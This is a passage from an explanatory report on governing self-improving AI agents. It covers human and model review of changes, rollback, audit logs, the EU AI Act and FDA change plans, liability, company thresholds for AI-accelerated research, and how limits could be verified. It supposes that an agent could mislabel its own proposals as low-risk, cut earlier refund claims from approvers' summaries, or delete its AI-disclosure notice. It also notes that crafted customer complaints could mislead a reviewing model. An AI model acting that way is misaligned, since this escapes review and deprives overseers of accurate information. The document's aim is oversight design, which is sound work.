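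Sorting changes by risk lets reviewers focus on those that could do the most harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person review any new skill for high-stakes use, such as in finance, before it joins the permanent library. The retailer might read every change to the refund code or the approver's summaries, and approve changes to greetings automatically. If eight of the 40 changes are high-risk, reading them takes four hours. But changes can be sorted wrongly, because a harmless-looking edit can have wide effects. A one-line instruction to keep messages brief could also shorten the approver's summaries. And an agent that labels its own proposals could mark them as low-risk, so that nobody reads them.

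Another model could read all 40 in minutes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes verifiers, which have guarantees of soundness, from judges, which don't, and a model that gives its opinion of code is a judge. A judge's errors can be systematic. During development, the judges used by Tayebati and colleagues wrongly penalised agents for calling the oversight system's own tools. The researchers found this error in 14% of the explanations they sampled, and the share fell to 0.17% after the judges were given new instructions. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also overlook the same faults. Tan warns that outsiders could craft inputs to steer what a self-rewriting system writes. Customers could do this through their complaints, and the same text might also mislead the reviewing model.

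Human reviewers may become less vigilant as the system improves. Tan draws this lesson from driver-assistance systems, where the person monitoring the automation becomes less vigilant as it grows more competent. A reviewer who has approved 500 good proposals in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The retailer can measure this by planting faulty proposals in the queue.

It would be sensible to have a model read every proposed change, while people read the high-risk group and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often the sorting goes wrong. The retailer can also limit the number of proposals. If a reviewer has four hours a day, the nightly job can submit its eight most promising changes and discard the others. The agent would improve more slowly, but a person would read every change.

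### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an agent's earlier behaviour is harder than restoring its old code, which engineers can do in seconds if they have kept it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 27 of 435 works related to agents with lasting state offered any kind of rollback. That count combines restoring an agent's internal records, undoing a half-finished task and undoing effects outside the system. Even fewer offered a way to undo outside effects.

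Suppose a faulty version runs for a week and saves a note that customers who report missing parcels have usually received them. If the retailer restores only the old code, the agent will still read that note. In Tallam's experiment, about two-thirds of a change in an agent's style survived in this way. Restoring last week's memory as well would remove the note, but also every genuine record made since then, such as customers' new addresses. It would be better to label each note with the version that wrote it and delete selectively. Even then, Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a record often leaves summaries that the agent made from it.

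*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) pairs rollback with compensating actions, where these exist, for effects outside the system. The retailer can ask for an overpayment back or reopen a complaint that the agent wrongly refused, but it can't recover a customer who has gone elsewhere. Limited release is useful partly because it means reversal comes too late for fewer customers.

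Restoring an earlier version of an agent shouldn't restore its permissions. Zhu and Wang treat the restored copy as a new version that needs fresh authorisation, even if its code is identical to the old one. Otherwise a rollback could restore a permission that staff had withdrawn, or refill a refund budget that the agent had already spent.

An audit can fail because the version that made a decision no longer exists. Suppose a customer disputes a refusal from three months ago. The agent may have rewritten itself 90 times since then, and if each version overwrote the one before, nobody can examine the version that refused. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, recommends that records identify the agent, session and model that produced each version and the person who gave the instruction. Records should also show whether the evidence that the version works dates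 from after the change. In the work *Soei* examined, about one in four episodes that changed code ended without verification, although a person was present at the end of each.

The retailer has to record this information at the time. Without that record, as Ding and colleagues explain, auditors can only inspect the agent's present state and guess what caused an earlier action. For each decision, the log should identify the model, the exact prompts, tools and code, the notes the agent retrieved, and who approved the version. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording an agent's rules in the same log as its actions. Each self-modification is then logged, and an auditor can replay a run as it was before the change. The design has not yet been used in a working self-improving agent.

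Replay may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, so the retailer should keep the model's full input and output text for each disputed kind of decision.

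## Deciding when a changed system needs new legal approval

The law requires some products to be approved again after certain changes, even if the company has tested and approved those changes itself. Under product law, the maker usually shows that one design meets the rules, sometimes with an outside body checking, and then sells copies of it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the EU's general guidance on later changes. A product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard is different or the risk greater. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

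### How the EU AI Act treats change

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that adaptiveness means self-learning, which lets a system's behaviour change during use, and that the word "may" makes it optional. A spam filter that never changes and an agent that rewrites itself every night can therefore both be AI systems, and adaptiveness alone doesn't put the agent in a stricter category.

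Most of the Act's heavy duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

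A later change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if both of these conditions hold:

- The provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Article 43 then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user will keep using the system. Schnurr points out that, under the EU's general guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

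Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed these changes in advance. It describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The exception therefore suits a model that retrains on fresh data better than an agent that reorganises its own components.

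The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission distinguishes this from a system's objectives, which are internal. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. A self-evolving system could therefore replace its objective without changing its stated purpose. This would be a substantial modification only if it affected compliance.

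Providers have some control over how often they face reassessment. Schnurr notes that a provider can define the scope of the initial assessment broadly or narrowly. A broad scope leaves room for later changes without reassessment, but the provider must demonstrate more at the start.

A long series of small changes might also escape the rule, because each is too minor to count. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether the changes add up to a substantial modification, though this would cost providers more. The check seems worth the cost for a self-evolving system, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a steady decline.

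### Which duties apply now

The rules on substantial modification have little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of prohibited practices |
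| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

Article 43 is not postponed, but it depends on the postponed part of the Act, which defines high-risk systems and sets the requirements for assessing them. Providers also have little technical guidance. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by that date.

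High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A self-evolving system could redesign itself and suddenly lose an exemption that a conventional product could keep for years. Its provider would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The exemption doesn't explicitly allow for changes determined in advance, so a provider can't assume that the Article 43 exception for such changes also applies to it.

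### Change plans for medical devices

The United States has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it first applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without new applications, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thinks these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

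The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** The maker lists each planned modification and the performance that the device should have afterwards.
- **A protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker fixes the pass marks in advance.
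- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A change outside the plan still needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the device's intended use. If a maker departs from the protocol when making a change, the plan doesn't cover that change. Changing the plan itself generally requires the FDA's agreement.

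Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model twice a year on new photographs from the same types of camera. Each new version must then pass a test on photographs of 400 patients with the disease, none of which the company uses for training. The test measures sensitivity, the share of these patients that the software detects, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 87%.

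In spring, the retrained model detects 368 of the 400 patients, or 92%. The lower end of the interval is

$$0.92 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400}} \approx 0.893$$

The model passes at 89.3%. If it also meets the plan's other criteria, such as a limit on false alarms, the company can release it without a new application. A model that detected 89% of the patients would fail because the lower end of its interval would be about 86%. The company would then have to keep the old version in service.

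In autumn, the company's engineers find that the same photographs can reveal glaucoma, another eye disease, and they add a warning for it. The plan doesn't cover this change. The device now has a new medical use, so the company needs a new submission however well the warning performs.

The AI Act would probably lead to the same results once its requirements cover medical devices. The retraining would not be a substantial modification if the provider had documented and assessed it in advance. Adding the glaucoma warning would be a substantial modification because it changes the intended purpose.

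An update covered by a change plan can still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital in which one system scores the risk of surgery and another uses those scores to set alarm thresholds for patients it monitors on the ward. An update covered by the plan makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system may now perform worse because its makers validated it with the old scores. Neither device has undergone a substantial modification on its own, yet the risk to patients has changed.

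### When the system invents the change

Both procedures suit changes that people can describe beforehand. When a company retrains the retinal software, the inputs, outputs and purpose stay the same, so an assessor can approve the retraining method once and rely on tests afterwards. But a system that writes its own code is useful partly because it finds changes that nobody listed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changed its code to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, which its designers hadn't specified in advance.

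A provider could instead describe limits on the changes, asking for permission to let an agent rewrite a routine in any way as long as it keeps the same inputs and outputs and passes a fixed set of tests. One argument for this approach is that a better routine isn't more dangerous just because a program wrote it. But the assessor would lack a description of the change, which helps in deciding which cases to test. The FDA's requirement to consider changes together would also be harder to satisfy, because an open-ended series of changes has no fixed list of combinations to examine.

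It is unclear whether such limits would count as changes "pre-determined by the provider" under the AI Act. Schnurr interprets the exception as covering learning from users or the environment if the provider anticipated and assessed it and the results stay within the limits of the risk assessment. This interpretation somewhat supports approving a range of outcomes, but applying it to code that nobody has yet seen would stretch it considerably, especially if the code could change the safeguards. The FDA's approach is less flexible because the agency expects the maker to specify the modifications.

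Under either procedure, the checks before installation would therefore also have to separate changes the approved plan covers from changes that might need a new assessment. People will often have to judge whether a change affects compliance.

The AI Act is also written for modifications made by a person or company. If a customer substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system, the customer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. An agent can't become a provider, because the Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person or a public body. When an agent changes itself on a customer's computers, either the vendor that gave it this ability or the customer that directs its work could be responsible. Schnurr finds a similar problem when an agent drifts into a high-risk use that nobody chose, and recommends that regulators issue guidance.

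### Who is liable for harm

Approval rules determine whether a system may be used, while liability rules determine who pays if it causes harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict its later behaviour, so holding them responsible would be unjust, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

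Responsibility depends largely on what people need to be able to predict. The retailer could have known that an agent rewarded for speed and allowed to edit the approver's summaries might leave out something important, even if it could not have known that the agent would remove earlier refund claims on a particular night. It chose to run the agent anyway, and people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out.

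Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people typically set the goals of such machines and can stop or adjust them, and that these people are therefore responsible. His argument is weaker where people supervise the system in name only, as with the retailer's nightly job. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021, arguing that there is no responsibility gap because existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for new technology.

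Other philosophers think compensation solves only part of the problem. John Danaher wrote in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody deserves the punishment. In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several gaps, including one in blame and one in the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions. A rule that compensates victims could leave both of those gaps open.

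The law can still decide who pays, because product liability doesn't require fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. This largely rejects Matthias's conclusion as it applies to compensation, because an unpredictable design becomes a reason to hold the manufacturer liable.

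Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Under the new directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. If an update made the retinal software miss cases of disease, its maker couldn't avoid liability by proving that the original version worked. A manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time, although member states can restrict this. Manufacturers would probably struggle to use that defence if a self-evolving agent dropped a safeguard, because researchers have already published evidence of this kind of failure.

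The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, including technical records, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### What the retailer has to do

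The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because ordinary complaint handling isn't among the areas in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists those areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. If so, the agent needs no conformity assessment, which leaves no assessed design to compare its changes against when looking for a substantial modification. It could then rewrite itself every day without new approval under the Act.

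Some duties still apply to every version. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, even though the rules for high-risk systems were delayed. Under these rules, customers must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. If the notice telling them this is a sentence in a prompt, a nightly rewrite could delete it to shorten the conversation. The retailer should therefore keep the notice in code that the agent cannot change.

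A rewrite might also move the agent into a high-risk area. Suppose the nightly job finds that some employees approve refunds faster than others and starts sending proposals to the fastest. Annex III lists systems intended to allocate work based on individual behaviour as high-risk. It is unclear whether the agent would become high-risk at once, because the retailer never intended this use. But the retailer could hardly rely on its lack of intent if it noticed the change and left it in place.

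For comparison, here is how the test for substantial modification might apply if the agent were already high-risk:

| Nightly change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Rewords greetings | No new assessment, because compliance is unaffected |
| Changes how many days late a parcel must be to count as lost, within an assessed range | No new assessment, because the provider planned for it |
| Leaves earlier refund claims out of the approver's summaries | New assessment if this weakens human oversight and the provider hadn't planned for it |
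| Sends proposals to the fastest approver | New assessment if this changes the intended purpose or affects compliance |

The Product Liability Directive would rarely help the retailer's customers, because a wrongly refused refund is a purely financial loss. The customers would rely on contract and consumer law, under which the retailer owes a valid refund whoever wrote the routine that refused it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

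## Deciding when self-improvement must slow or stop

The retailer can stop its agent from changing by switching off one nightly job, but an AI company has no single job to switch off, because the change happens across a series of models and the research that produces each successor. Staff use the current model to write training code and run experiments, then train a new model that helps with the next round. No program in this loop has to edit itself, so the process is closer to the feedback Good described than to the retailer's agent. Each round takes months and a great deal of computing power, and produces a new set of weights.

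People still make many of the decisions in AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's timeline of this work gives no date for the last stage, in which agents would build and train models themselves.

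John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next for years. It is not obvious when this becomes recursive self-improvement, and companies define the term differently. Any company that wants a stopping rule therefore has to choose the point at which it applies.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets thresholds for AI research ability and the safeguards that should follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated research that can be met in either of two ways. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace at which Anthropic's models improve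 could double, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate.

To identify a doubling, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

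The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it let the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.

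The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set two levels. The first covered models whose use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The second covered models that could fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

| Threshold | What the company measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of improvement across models, or ability to replace all research staff | Record critical development work and search it for threats; security research; alignment assessments; risk reports with outside review |
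| OpenAI, High (2025) | Help that a model gives each researcher | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Superhuman research ability, or five times the 2024 speed | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | Effect of AI on the pace of progress | Stronger security; review of a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
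| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Ability to replace a whole research team | Stronger security again; the same review |

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions in the table predate the acceleration that evaluators measured in 2026, so anyone relying on them should check for revisions.

A company whose models were improving at twice the old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold, and probably Google DeepMind's first one, while remaining far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. In these texts, halting development is the stated response only at OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic lists more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

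A company may also cross a threshold based on the pace of progress before anyone can show that it has. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so a faster trend appears only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic's rule deals with this delay by also counting the pace the company expects, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores.

### How near the companies are

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March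 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

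The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the results from released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation less plausible.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else contributed 0.2. This would satisfy Anthropic's condition that AI be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

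Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company's progress. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half on training runs that it can't speed up. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

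$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

The same caution applies to counts of merged code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output is not the same as doubling the pace of progress, a distinction Anthropic makes in its own policy.

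Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

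METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders trying to judge whether the gains will level off therefore have METR's conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about how to describe the acceleration. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and figures in the private version of its risk report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking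 that they had not crossed it by then, while Ajeya Cotra of METR has since concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. In May, an earlier METR review (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

Anthropic then changed its own assessment in just over a week. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, before its public share offering, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade press report, adds that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically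 possible.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second a single model. Anthropic did not specify in the amendment how much acceleration it expected or when. It said it was still "evaluating the implications", so meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any work.

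OpenAI announced in September that it had developed an automated "research intern". Fortune reports that the company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined work.

An intern of this kind falls short of the superhuman research scientist described in OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it reaches the High level is less clear, because that depends on how much a model helps every researcher, not on which tasks it can finish.

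### Changes between training runs

Companies that reassess a model only after training can miss important changes, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that current safety frameworks have this weakness. Developers do test models with good scaffolds, but they schedule new assessments around training, so nobody may examine a scaffold that agents rewrite between assessments.

Suppose a company assesses a model in March and plans the next assessment for September, when it will have trained a successor. In June, its agents rewrite the scaffold that plans experiments, and the model, with its weights unchanged, now completes research tasks it failed in March. The company is running a more capable research system than the one it assessed, but its rules don't require another assessment until September. AIDE² improved a research agent in eight days without changing any model's weights, so such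 gains can come much faster than in this example.

Nobody knows how large this gap is at the leading companies. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite one experiment, by Xue and Yang (2026), in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than more structured methods with a strong model, but worse with a medium one. If the pattern holds elsewhere, scaffold changes will matter more as models improve, and a schedule that was adequate for older models may not be for newer ones.

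A company could reassess after training, on fixed dates, and whenever a new scaffold raises scores on a standard set of research tasks by more than a stated amount. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress partly closes the gap left by reassessing only after training, because it counts faster progress from either weights or scaffolds. But the warning will come late if the company waits to observe that progress.

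### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing some of its work. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait may grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

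Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". But the delay may set back the next model's abilities by less than six weeks, because postponing pretraining doesn't by itself stop the research that feeds into it.

If that research continues, Anthropic's staff may start training in January with better methods than they had in November and so recover much of the lost time. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to finish security and alignment work it would otherwise have skipped.

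The 14-day wait has a similar weakness. It helps only if people use the two weeks for tests that could lead them to keep the model out of research. It also applies only to new models, so a new scaffold around an old model would not trigger it.

### Proposals to limit self-improvement

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, signed a statement listing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule lets a person refuse, and it doesn't depend on forecasts or benchmark trends.

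However, the rule covers some harmless systems and may miss dangerous ones. The retailer's agent breaks it every night because nobody approves the rewrites. An AI company could satisfy it by having a manager approve one training run, even if AI had written the code, chosen the data and designed the tests. The rule would work better if it specified which steps need approval and what the approver must be able to understand.

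Heads of state took up the subject in September 2026 with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies can't manage these risks alone and called the proposal for an international governance institution an excellent first step. But he wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers learn how to make it safe. He argued that incidents were becoming more severe and that companies could not be trusted to police themselves. He also opposed any law that would shield companies from liability.

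In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits will be great, and people can build it safely. He would instead slow development with laws that require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits on self-improvement.

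This argument works better against a ban on AI development than against Brakel's proposal, because a company could stop using its newest models for AI research and still sell them to hospitals and shops. Brakel also calls for investment in technology that could verify an international agreement, to address competition with China. The weak point in his proposal is that he doesn't say what research would be enough to end the limit, so a temporary limit could last indefinitely.

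A limit also has to distinguish dangerous self-improvement from ordinary programming. Jackson addresses this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, by asking which configurations need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

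Looking at configurations would let a company go on using coding assistants without special permission. A model that drafts code for engineers to review might count as routine, while one that chooses experiments, trains its successor and writes the successor's tests might not. But a laboratory could move from the first arrangement to the second by delegating one small task at a time, so assessors would need to review the whole arrangement regularly.

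Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less concerned with the pace inside laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly, because people and organisations take time to adopt a technology and adapt to it. They also doubt that benchmark scores show how useful AI is in professional work, because the tasks easiest to score tend to be least like that work. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build powerful AI.

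The retailer illustrates their point. Even if a much better model became available tomorrow, it could not issue refunds until the retailer connected it to the payment system and decided whom to hold responsible. An AI company faces fewer obstacles when it uses its own model for research, and can give the model to its staff long before any customer or regulator sees it. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. Slow institutions may delay AI's effects on most workplaces, but they will also be slow to notice or restrain a laboratory that is speeding up.

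The disagreement depends partly on how much gains on checkable tasks carry over to choosing research directions. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't measure this. As long as people have to make the difficult choices, they will limit the pace however fast the agents work. The company will lose that limit, one of the main natural ones, if AI starts to make those choices well.

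### Who could verify a limit

A company's own staff can see the most, but they have an interest in the result. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. To check a 14-day wait, such evaluators could compare the date a new model first became available to staff with a log of the research jobs the model ran. A program outside the research team's control should keep that log, for the same reason the retailer keeps its logs out of its agent's reach.

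METR's work at Anthropic shows what evaluators can learn with good access, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact the findings. For a limit to be binding, evaluators would need the right to see the relevant records and to announce a breach, even if the details stayed secret. A government could grant both rights. It could also demand evidence itself, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read what the public can't, which would make it easier to check a company's claims while protecting its methods from competitors.

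An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to verify, because neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors read its laboratories' code. Brakel proposes verifying it through hardware. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records.

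Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If each chip's snapshots would reveal its part in the run, then inspecting 300 chips at random gives a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

of finding at least one that took part. This assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with them.

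The method would be much less useful against self-improvement through scaffolds. Agents can rewrite a scaffold with little computing power, and a chip that runs a model for research does much the same work as one that runs it for customers. Countries could therefore agree on verifiable limits to large training runs before they could verify limits on scaffold changes, which would require access to a company's code, its agents' permissions and the record of which changes it installed.
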